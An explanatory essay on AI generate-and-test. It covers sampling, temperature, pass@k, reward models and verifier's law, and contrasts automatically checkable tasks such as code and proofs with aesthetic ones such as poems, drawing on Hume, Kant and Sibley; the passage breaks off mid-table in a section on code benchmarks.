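# Verifiable and aesthetic tasks: why AI generate-and-test works for code but struggles with artistic judgement

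## What generate-and-test is, and why selection matters

Generate-and-test is a way of solving problems in two steps. A generator produces many candidate answers, and a selection step keeps the ones it accepts. The idea is older than computers, and early artificial intelligence relied on it heavily, but for decades people had to build a special generator for each kind of problem. Language and image models have removed that need. One model can produce a thousand computer programs, sonnets or logos using only some computing time. Each output a model produces for a given task is a candidate.

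Generating many candidates is only as useful as the method for picking out the good ones. In a verifiable task, a program can decide reliably and with little computation whether a candidate succeeds. For example, a program can test whether code returns the right results, and a proof checker can examine every step of a formal proof and accept or reject it. Writing a story or painting a picture is an aesthetic task, in which success depends on how good the result seems to people with some taste.

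### How a model draws a candidate

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, gives the example of a model continuing the words "The study found that". The model might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

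One draw may therefore continue with "participants" and the next with "students". Every later choice depends on the text so far, so one different word near the start can change the rest of the passage. The probabilities of the chosen tokens also multiply. If a short poem has forty tokens, and the model gave each chosen token a probability of one half, that exact poem had about one chance in a trillion of appearing. A second draw will almost certainly be worded differently, though it may resemble the first in everything a reader cares about.

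Many image models get their variety from random noise instead. A diffusion model starts with a grid of noise and removes the noise in small steps until a picture that fits the request remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture.

For language models, a setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest words. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, set out the standard formula. If z_v is the model's score for token v and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing v is

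P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two tokens, which the formula raises to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, "participants" in the example above is about 2.7 times as likely as "students". At 0.5 it is about 7.1 times as likely, and at 2 only about 1.6 times.

At a temperature of zero, the model takes the top-scoring token at every step, yet identical requests often produce different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces the variation to the way servers batch requests. Batch size changes with the load and affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the results. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that in the company's test of one large model, 1,000 identical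 requests produced 80 different answers, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. That is far too little variety to search through, so people who use generate-and-test set the temperature above zero.

Raising the temperature further can make answers worse. Kong and Lin tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model compares answers with those of a reference system. Llama won 25.7% of comparisons at a temperature of 0.7, 23.4% at 1.0 and 8.6% at 1.5. The exact figures are specific to that model, but we should expect some loss with other models too, because a higher temperature flattens the distribution and gives more weight to the thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. No single temperature was best for everything, either. In 245 simulated social conversations, switching between moderate temperatures reversed the outcome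 of 16 to 17% of the individual goals.

### A thousand functions and a thousand poems

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order, and for a four-line poem to read at a friend's wedding. The model generates 1,000 candidates for each.

The person has written five unit tests for the function. Each is a small program that feeds the function an input and compares its output with the right answer. The inputs are [3, 1, 2], an empty list, a list already in order, a list with negative numbers, and [2, 2, 1], which repeats a number. Here, a test means any automatic check that returns pass or fail. A script runs every candidate against all five tests, and because the lists are tiny, it finishes all 5,000 checks in seconds. A function that throws away repeated numbers fails on [2, 2, 1] and is rejected without anyone reading it. Any function that passes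 will do, so the person takes the first.

Current models write a sorting function correctly almost every time, so 1,000 draws are more than the job needs. Drawing many times matters on harder tasks. If each draw has a chance p of being correct, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of k draws is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this coverage, or pass@k. When p is one in a thousand, a single draw will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 draws give a 63% chance of at least one success and 5,000 give more than 99%. Tests make that success usable by identifying it among the failures.

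With the poems, a program can discard those with five lines or the wrong names, but someone has to read the rest. Reading 1,000 poems once, at fifteen seconds each, takes a little over four hours and does not settle which is best. Comparing every poem with every other would take 499,500 comparisons. A knockout tournament would take 999, assuming the reader's verdicts stay consistent from the first round to the last.

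Selection here needs a judge, a person or a model that rates or compares candidates for quality. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N, drawing N candidates and keeping the one the judge scores highest. How much this helps depends on the judge. If the judge ranks poems exactly as the friend would, the best of four beats a single new draw four times in five, because each of the five poems is equally likely to be the best and four of them were in the batch. The best of 1,000 beats a new draw 1,000 times in 1,001. If the judge picks at random, the chosen poem beats a new draw only half the time, however many candidates there were. A real judge of poems will usually fall somewhere between these two cases, and it is hard to know where.

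*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) also separates coverage, the share of problems that at least one candidate solves, from precision, how often the correct candidates can be identified. Unit tests and proof checkers identify them automatically. For mathematical word problems, which had no such check, coverage kept rising with more samples while the usual methods of choosing an answer levelled off. Those problems have right answers and poems don't, so choosing among poems may be harder still.

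### From choosing to training

No one can read millions of poems, so developers train a separate model, called the reward model, to score them. In the usual procedure, which *From Tokens To Agents* describes, people rank several responses to the same request, and the reward model learns to predict those rankings and give any new response a numerical score. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which means training a model to raise a score, to make the language model's high-scoring responses more probable. For code, the score can instead come from tests, and for a mathematics problem, from a comparison with the known answer.

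Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can use the same score at different points. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and uses the score to choose among its outputs, while reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model so that even a single draw tends to score well. A mistake in the score affects both methods, but it spreads further in training. If the reward model overrates poems that rhyme "heart" with "start", best-of-N will pick such a poem when the model happens to produce one, whereas a model trained on that score will write them by default.

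### Where the idea comes from

In the 1950s, programs that proved theorems in logic worked by generating possible steps and evaluating them. DENDRAL, first prototyped in 1965, applied the method to a practical problem in chemistry, working out the structure of an unknown molecule. As Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues describe in *DENDRAL* (1993), the chemist supplied a mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into under bombardment. The generator could list every arrangement of the atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow, each exactly once. The tester predicted the spectrum of each arrangement, compared it with the measured one, and rejected poor matches. A planning program also ruled out whole families of structures before the generator reached them, which moved part of the test into the generator. Reinforcement learning similarly moves part of the test into a language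 model.

Lindsay and colleagues stress that DENDRAL took on a narrow problem with a clear measure of success. Even so, the program's constraints did not always leave a single answer. In one sample session with the generator, a user entered ten constraints on a compound with the formula C12H14O, and 47 structures remained. Lindsay and colleagues write that when the list was short enough to inspect, the chemist's own judgement and intuition might be good enough to guess the right structure. So the practice of having a program narrow the candidates and a person choose from the rest is at least half a century old. The chemist was guessing at a fact, though, because one of the structures on the list was the molecule in the sample.

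In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell described human creativity in a similar way. He proposed that people produce ideas without knowing in advance which will work and keep the ones that do, a process he called blind variation and selective retention. In *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's most prolific later advocate, identifies the philosopher Alexander Bain as a forerunner. Bain wrote in 1855 that the inventor's only hope was to "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments". Simonton lists the generate-and-test of AI programs as the same concept under another name.

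In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), Simonton puts the idea into a formula. Let p be the initial probability that a person comes up with an idea, u its eventual usefulness, and v how much the person knows about that usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The creativity of the idea is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea that comes to mind at once, and that the person already knows will work, scores zero. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. Selection matters when v is low, because the only way to learn what an idea is worth is to produce it and look. When v is high, there is already a recipe, so there is no need to generate a thousand candidates.

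Simonton distinguishes creators' own assessments of their work from other people's, and observes that physicists may have a reasonable idea of how colleagues will rate their work, psychologists less of one, and poets less still. Gabora (2013) rejects the theory as a framework for creativity, arguing that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* affected the criteria by which he judged the next, so the sketches are not a set of rivals to select from. A reader's criteria may also change over the course of twenty wedding poems, as they tire of sunsets and begin to want a joke, whereas a unit test applies the same standard to every function.

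Selection can continue over several rounds. Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter on Campbell's ideas, describes cumulative selection as taking the best candidates, varying them and choosing again. Whether this helps depends on what can be learned from a near miss. A thief guessing a four-digit bank code learns only to avoid repeating a wrong guess, and may have to try all 10,000 codes. A farmer trying different amounts of fertiliser learns from each harvest whether to use more or less. Similarly, when a sorting function passes four tests out of five, the failed test points to the fault. A poem that almost works helps the next round only if the judge can say what is missing and still wants the same thing when the new batch arrives.

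### Generating, judging, or no agreed standard

It is not obvious which part of the process fails when the task is art. The generator may be at fault. Perhaps none of the 1,000 poems is worth reading, so even a reader with perfect taste would find nothing to select. Unlimited sampling would almost surely solve this problem. In *Monkey Business*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues recall the theorem that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type the works of Shakespeare, and the same is true of a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability. But a thousand samples are far too few to rely on that guarantee, especially if most of them are variations on one competent poem. Some studies count against this explanation because they found that readers preferred AI writing to human writing. If the explanation is still right, the remedy is a better or more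 varied generator.

The good poem may instead be among the candidates, as the 612th one generated. Any experienced reader who got that far would recognise it, but nobody does, and the reward model ranks it three-hundredth. In that case the generator is good enough, and effort should go into building judges that can score every poem and still notice what an experienced reader notices.

Two experienced readers may also go through the whole pile and choose different poems without either being mistaken. A more accurate judge would not help, because there is no single correct ranking. Somebody has to decide whose taste counts. That is easy enough for a wedding poem, since the couple can say what they like, but much harder for a model that writes for millions of people. Averaging their preferences may select a poem that few of them would have chosen.

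More than one of these explanations can apply to the same task, but experiments can tell them apart. If patient readers go through all the generated poems and find none they like, the problem is the generator. If they find good poems and agree on which they are, but a judging method that takes less effort misses them, the problem is that method. If they find good poems but disagree on which they are, the task lacks a shared standard.

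## Deciding how far a task can be checked

Most real tasks fall between the sorting function and the wedding poem, with some requirements that a program can check and others that depend on taste. It helps to separate the two kinds of requirement before generating a thousand candidates, because the split determines how many a person will have to look at.

### Five conditions for a checkable task

A Sudoku may take half an hour to fill in and a minute to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, can require searching hundreds of websites, but confirming a proposed answer usually takes far less work.

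For other tasks, checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. It would take years to find out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people, though anyone can propose it in a few seconds.

Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train a model on a task. The table applies them to the sorting function and the wedding poem.

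| Condition | Sorting function | Wedding poem |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which answers are good | "Ascending order" has one meaning | Readers may disagree |
| Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds | Milliseconds | About fifteen seconds for one quick reading |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Thousands in parallel | Every extra poem uses up more of a reader's time |
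| Low noise: the result follows true quality closely | Yes, if the tests include the awkward inputs | The same reader may feel differently tomorrow |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many answers | Share of tests passed, or running speed | A mark out of ten, if the reader can apply it steadily |

Most benchmarks don't meet the condition of continuous reward, because a single pass or fail doesn't rank anything. Wei's remedy is to average results over many problems, so that a model that passes 45 out of 100 ranks above one that passes 30.

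Wei concludes from these conditions that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and calls this "verifier's law". Wei also makes the bolder claim that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning is that a neural network learns by making many small corrections, and a fast, accurate check allows more corrections and makes each one more informative.

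Wei's evidence is that researchers have proposed many easily verified benchmarks and models have so far solved most of them. This supports the bolder claim better than it supports the law. As Wei notes, a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the history of benchmarks shows little about how models do on hard-to-verify tasks. "Proportional" is also figurative, since nobody has a unit for verifiability.

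Wei's leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has language models propose programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can measure any proposed packing instantly, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better, so the problem meets all five conditions. AlphaEvolve needed only one good packing, so it did not have to learn anything that carried over to other problems. A couple who want a poem for their wedding also need only one good result, but they have no program to measure it.

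People can often make a task easier to check by preparing beforehand. With good test cases, people can check a solution to a programming problem without reading the code line by line, and an answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous Dutch players settles many answers, but people must still look up the obscure ones.

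An answer key is less useful than a set of test cases for choosing among candidate answers to a new problem, because nobody has the key yet. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own tests from problems that a program can check only with privileged information, such as the true answer. Developers can still use answer keys to train a model on old problems. The mathematical word problems that Brown and colleagues studied were of the second kind. The researchers marked the candidates using known answers, which a person with a new problem would not have.

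### When checking is harder than making

One objection is that making something can be easier than checking it, even when the requirement is precise. Suppose the task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Similarly, a computer can quickly produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two.

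There are two good ways to deal with solutions that are hard to check. The first is to reject any that are not obviously fine, since the person who asked for a program does not have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need a precision instrument to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but can ask for a taller one instead. The second is to require evidence with each solution. For example, if a number is supplied with its two prime factors, checking that it is the product of two primes takes one multiplication and two quick primality tests. In the theory of computation, verifying a solution normally means checking evidence of this kind.

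These replies work less well when something is pushing candidates towards the checker's blind spots. It is hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a hole once somebody points to it, because a single input that breaks the code is enough. One can therefore have a second program or person look for holes, and fix each one. But this never proves that no holes remain, since that is a claim about every possible input, and an attacker needs only one exception. Wei's Instagram example has the same difficulty. A layperson can see that photographs upload, but not that a stranger is unable to read private messages.

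Large-scale generate-and-test can create this pressure even without an attacker. If one program in ten thousand is wrong in a way that the tests miss, someone who generates five candidates probably won't get one, but someone who generates a hundred thousand and keeps whatever passes will keep about ten.

Engineers often make checking easier by narrowing what they accept. Many websites refuse raw HTML from users because it is hard to be sure that an arbitrary piece of HTML is harmless. They accept a simpler formatting language instead, in which users cannot write anything dangerous. A programmer can likewise ask a model for a sorting function and a formal proof that it sorts every list, then discard every candidate whose proof fails.

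A reader with a pile of poems can use the first reply and discard every poem that is not plainly good. The second reply is harder to apply, because it is not clear what evidence of its quality could accompany a poem.

### Why taste resists a written test

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling but denied that all feelings are equally good. He borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who tasted wine from a barrel. Both said it was good, but one tasted a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Bystanders laughed at them until someone emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather thong.

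The key is as close as Hume comes to a test, but it proved only that the men could detect leather and iron, not that the wine was good. To establish quality, Hume relied on the joint verdict of "true judges", people with good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparison and freedom from prejudice. He also pointed to lasting admiration, as readers in Paris and London still admired Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years before.

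If Hume is right, aesthetic tasks might meet the condition of objective truth and still fail on speed and scale, because qualified judges are rare and it takes centuries to see which works survive. Hume also allowed for differences in taste that no judge could settle. He wrote that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that none of these preferences is a mistake.

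In the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguished calling something pleasant from calling it beautiful. Someone who calls a wine pleasant is speaking only for themselves, while someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone to agree. Yet they cannot prove that it is beautiful, because the judgement rests on a feeling of pleasure and not on any rule that the poem satisfies. Kant wrote that if someone read him a poem he disliked and cited famous critics in its defence, he would stop his ears sooner than let their arguments decide the matter. On this view, no one can supply a proof of a poem's beauty the way they can supply a number's prime factors for others to check.

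The English philosopher Frank Sibley's version of the argument is the most useful for designing a test. "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) separates features that anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can notice, such as pale colours or curved lines, from qualities that take taste to perceive, such as grace, delicacy or garishness. The qualities depend on the features, so a small change in a line can destroy a drawing's grace. But Sibley argued that no list of features guarantees the quality. The same pale colours and thin lines that make one drawing delicate may make another insipid.

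Sibley accepted that a work's features can rule out an aesthetic quality. If someone describes a painting as a couple of bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground, we can be sure without seeing it that it is not garish. A generate-and-test program may therefore be able to reject candidates on aesthetic grounds even where it can never certify one.

A reward model only has to predict what people will like, so it doesn't need the proof or guarantees that these arguments are about. Sibley accepted that certain features typically count towards delicacy, and a model trained on enough verdicts could learn such tendencies and be right most of the time. Its accuracy has to be measured by experiment, and is limited by how far human judges agree.

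### Appreciating a symphony and composing one

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson connected taste with the theory of computation in a 2006 blog post listing reasons to believe that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a program can check evidence for a "yes" that quickly, though finding the evidence may be much harder. If the two classes were the same, Aaronson wrote, "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart". Whether they are the same was still an open question in December 2026.

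Suppose a fast program V takes the score of a symphony, written as a string of n ones and zeros, and returns "yes" if the symphony is good. Finding a good symphony by trying every string would take up to 2^n runs of V, which is impractical for a long score. A related question is whether V accepts any symphony of that length that begins with a given string. Such a symphony is evidence for a "yes", and V can check it quickly, so the question belongs to NP. If P equalled NP, another program could answer it in polynomial time.

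That program would be enough to compose a symphony. We start with a 0 and use the program to check whether any good symphony starts that way. If one does, we keep the 0, and otherwise we change it to a 1. We then do the same for each later digit. If V accepts at least one string of length n, the score is complete after n runs of the program. A million-digit symphony would take a million runs instead of up to 2^1,000,000 trials, although each run could still take a very long time even if it finishes in polynomial time.

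All of this assumes that V exists, meaning that someone has captured a listener's appreciation in a fast program with a fixed verdict. No one has written such a program, and a listener can appreciate a symphony without being able to state the rule, or may judge it differently by the tenth hearing. A developer could use a reward model as V, since it is a fast program, but the search would then find whatever the reward model accepts, including any noise it wrongly accepts, and the user might still have nothing that an audience wants to hear.

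A proof that P and NP differ would mean that, for some problems in NP, no fast method works on every case. It would not show that machines cannot compose, because composing does not require solving every case. Composers write well in a few styles they know, and their taste changes as they write.

### Splitting a sonnet, a web page and a logo

For a particular task, the practical question is how much of it a program can take over. One way to find out is to work through the requirements in order:

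1. Write down everything a candidate must do or be, as yes-or-no questions where possible.
2. For each question, decide whether a program can answer it from the candidate alone, whether it also needs something prepared in advance, such as an answer key or a database, or whether only a judge can answer it.
3. Note what a "yes" is worth. It may settle the requirement, or it may only mean that the candidate has not failed yet.
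4. Run each check on a few examples that people already consider good, and see whether any of them fail.
5. Give whatever is left to a judge.

The table shows how three tasks divide.

| Task | A program can check | A program can help with | Left to taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Fourteen lines; required names | Rhyme, metre, copying from known poems | Whether the poem is moving, fresh or worth reading twice |
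| Web page | Links work; the form submits; text contrasts enough with its background | Ease of use, accuracy of image descriptions | Whether the page looks inviting and suits its owner |
| Logo | File format; number of colours; minimum line thickness | Legibility at small sizes, resemblance to existing trademarks | Whether the design is attractive, memorable and right for the company |

A strict test of sonnet form would reject some of Shakespeare's sonnets, even though the sonnet looks like the easiest of the three tasks to specify. Sonnet 99 has fifteen lines, Sonnet 126 has twelve, and Sonnet 145 has eight syllables to a line instead of the usual ten. Checking rhyme and metre requires a pronunciation dictionary prepared in advance, and even then "fire" can count as one syllable or two. A programmer has to choose between a loose check that accepts clumsy lines and a strict one that rejects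 good poems. The strict check is right for a school exercise on the sonnet form, but probably not for a wedding poem.

More of the web page can be tested, because much of its value lies in what visitors can do with it. The common accessibility standard requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text, which a program can calculate from the text and background colours. A program can also confirm that every image has a written description, though it is harder to check that the description is accurate. The owner could also show two designs to different visitors and count how many in each group buy something. This would measure part of what the program can't check, but it takes days or weeks, whereas Wei's condition allows only seconds. It also measures sales rather than beauty, and a garish page may sell more.

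With the logo, a program can enforce a two-colour limit and shrink the design to sixteen pixels to see whether text-recognition software still reads the name. An image search can find similar trademarks, though a person must decide whether the resemblance matters. These checks help little in choosing a logo, because thousands of dull designs would pass them all.

A short calculation shows how much such checks save. Suppose that a reader would like 1% of the candidates, that a check passes 90% of those, and that it passes 30% of the rest. The share of liked candidates among those that pass is then

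0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.029

About 306 of the 1,000 sonnets pass the check, including nine of the ten that the reader would like. At fifteen seconds each, reading them takes about an hour and a quarter, compared with a little over four hours for the full set. But if the check is unrelated to what the reader likes, and passes 30% of good and bad poems alike, the share of good poems stays at 1%. The reader has less to read but misses seven of the ten good poems. A check on form is worth running when the form matters in itself, or when poems that break it tend to be worse in other ways too.

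### Whether checkability predicts performance

If verifier's law holds, models should be strongest on tasks that programs can check. The evidence mostly fits that, though it comes more from AI research tasks than from art. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They cite an early result from their own open-ended evaluations, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents.

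The evaluation organisation METR has measured both sorts of task. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

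Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that on METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In one hard-to-score task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. A year earlier the designs were "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". Yet METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, which suggests that the bar was set below real usefulness. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a result that bears directly on aesthetic tasks because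 the models were acting as judges.

Kapoor and colleagues and METR can both be right, because performance can improve on both sorts of task while the gap between them grows. It is hard to tell how fast the gap is growing, because METR measures performance on one sort of task in hours and on the other by researchers' opinions of a design, and neither measure can be converted into the other. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

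A gap of this kind does not prove that checkability causes good performance, either. Developers have applied a great deal of reinforcement learning to code and mathematics, where automatic checks are available, as Wei's argument predicts. But code and mathematics also attract money and expert attention for other reasons.

Recording only whether a result is good enough to use can also hide slow progress. In one experiment, a researcher asked twelve models released over three years to reproduce a 2018 study by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which two programs debate which digit a handwritten image shows. One program argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels, and a small neural network picks the winner after seeing only six. The researcher listed fourteen requirements for a correct reproduction, gave each model three attempts,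 and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

When attempts were graded only as right or wrong, almost all of them failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 wrote code that looked mostly correct but had small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded.

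The researcher concluded that a task can look unverifiable because the attempts are too poor to grade. GPT-3's code was so confused that a fourteen-item checklist would barely have distinguished one attempt from another, though the same checklist distinguished later attempts well. Something similar could be true of fiction. If every story in a batch is flat, even a good judge will find it hard to rank them, and the judging will seem to be at fault.

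But the experiment covered only one task, and most of that task was code. The researcher could write the fourteen requirements because a published study already showed what a correct reproduction looks like. An editor could also write fourteen requirements for a short story, and the number met might well rise from one model to the next, but by Sibley's argument, a story could meet all fourteen and still be dull.

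## Sampling code and proofs against automatic tests

A program can do all the selecting for code and formal proofs, so the search can run for as long as someone will pay for the computing time, provided that the tests are good and the model sometimes produces a right answer.

### From a bug report to a working fix

Suppose a calendar program shows 1 March as the day after 28 February in 2028, which is a leap year. A programmer could repair it by generate-and-test as follows:

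1. Write the tests. One checks that the day after 28 February 2028 is the 29th, and it should fail on the program as it stands. Others protect what already works, such as the absence of a 29 February in 2027 and in 2100.
2. Draw candidates. The model receives the same code and the same bug report each time, at a temperature above zero, and proposes an edit.
3. Run them. A script applies each edit to a fresh copy of the program and runs every test, with a time limit because some candidates never halt.
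4. Return one that passes. The script can stop at the first success. If each draw succeeds with probability p, that takes 1/p draws on average, or 50 draws when p is 2%.

A formal proof starts with writing the theorem in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof checker then serves as the test. The same checker works for every theorem, so nobody has to write new tests for each problem, but somebody must still confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

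Some tests for code pass wrong programs (false positives), and others reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the tests of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, the tests failed at least one correct solution. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs but the tests accept only one, so a model needs extra samples to produce that output.

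### Estimating pass@k

The formula for coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^k, requires the chance p that a single draw is correct, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers therefore draw n candidates, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k candidates that contain only failures.

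Suppose 2 of 100 candidates are correct. A random batch of ten contains neither with probability (90/100) × (89/99), or about 0.81, so pass@10 is about 19%. A batch of fifty contains neither with probability (50/100) × (49/99), or about 0.25, so pass@50 is about 75%.

Putting p = 0.02 into the original formula is simpler, but the results, 18% for ten draws and 64% for fifty, come from a method that underestimates on average. The estimator above is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times. Any one estimate can still be far off when successes are rare. With one correct candidate among the 100 instead of two, pass@50 would be 50%, and with three it would be 88%.

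### Repeated sampling in 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* measured how far coverage rises when a model gets thousands of attempts. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 candidates per problem from two Llama 3 models on four problem sets: two of mathematical word problems, one of theorems to prove in Lean, and CodeContests. The fifth set was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and requests from GitHub. Each attempt there was a whole session in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct searched and edited a code repository, so the researchers stopped at 250 attempts per issue.

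One attempt solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, while 250 attempts solved 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt solved 24% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. Later models have since surpassed all of these results, but the growth in coverage with more attempts is still informative.

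If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. The model solved far fewer because the issues varied in difficulty. It solved some on most attempts and had almost no chance of solving many others. The first few attempts solve most of the easy issues, so each further gain takes more attempts than the last.

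Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often fits this pattern:

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The SWE-bench Lite results for 1 and 250 attempts give a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. The curve predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. If the curve held that far, reaching 70% would take about 2,600 attempts. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) used such curves to forecast coverage at 10,000 samples from only 1,000, with an average error of 3.84%. The fit was worst for the Lean proofs.

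More attempts did not help every model. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included less code. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of them with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

Without an automatic test, drawing more samples soon stopped helping much. For the mathematical word problems, the researchers also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three improved at first and levelled off at around 100 samples, although the paper's abstract puts the plateau at several hundred. On MATH, the harder set of word problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the best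 of the three selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting stalls on problems where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer once in a hundred samples and a particular wrong answer thirty times, drawing more samples only makes the vote more certain to pick the wrong one. A reward model could in principle pick out the rare right answer, but the one in the experiment did not do so reliably. A proof checker accepts a valid proof even when the other 9,999 candidates are invalid.

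### Lucky guesses

Some of the rise in coverage may come from guessing. Many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, so someone with a thousand guesses at each question could get a good share right without reading any of them. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested this by listing the most common answers in the benchmark's training problems and submitting the same list for every question.

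With 1,000 guesses, the list contained the right answer to 73% of the problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 samples, so the model was doing more than guessing. But ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%, so most of the model's advantage came from its first ten samples. Every Pythia model did worse than the list. On a set of factual questions, the list eventually beat sampling from the stronger models too.

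Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions with right answers and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. Brown and colleagues had earlier read 105 solutions with right answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier problems, and found that the reasoning was correct in more than 90%. The two results are compatible because a weak model is more likely to be right by luck.

The objection has much less force for code and proofs, because a test of the whole solution is harder to pass by luck than a check of the final number alone. Nobody can list the thousand most common programs and expect one of them to solve a new programming problem, and a Lean proof has to contain every step. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 attempts, yet the whole Pythia family scored zero on CodeContests.

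### Choosing among edits without the official tests

Another weakness of the 56% on SWE-bench Lite is that the successful edits were picked out by the benchmark's own tests, which the model could not see while it worked. Developers usually write such tests when they fix a bug, so a programmer facing a new bug does not have them yet.

The follow-up study, *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), dealt with this problem by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a test along with each edit. The model ran its test on the code before and after the edit, and could revise both the test and the edit. A good test fails on the original code, which shows that it detects the bug, and passes on the edited code. The system made ten pairs of edits and tests for each issue, then ran every edit against all the tests. It kept the three edits that passed the most tests and had the model write further tests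 to choose among them.

The researchers compared this with simpler ways of choosing from the same ten edits. They used SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark from which people had removed unclear issues and unfair tests.

| How the system chooses one of ten edits | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
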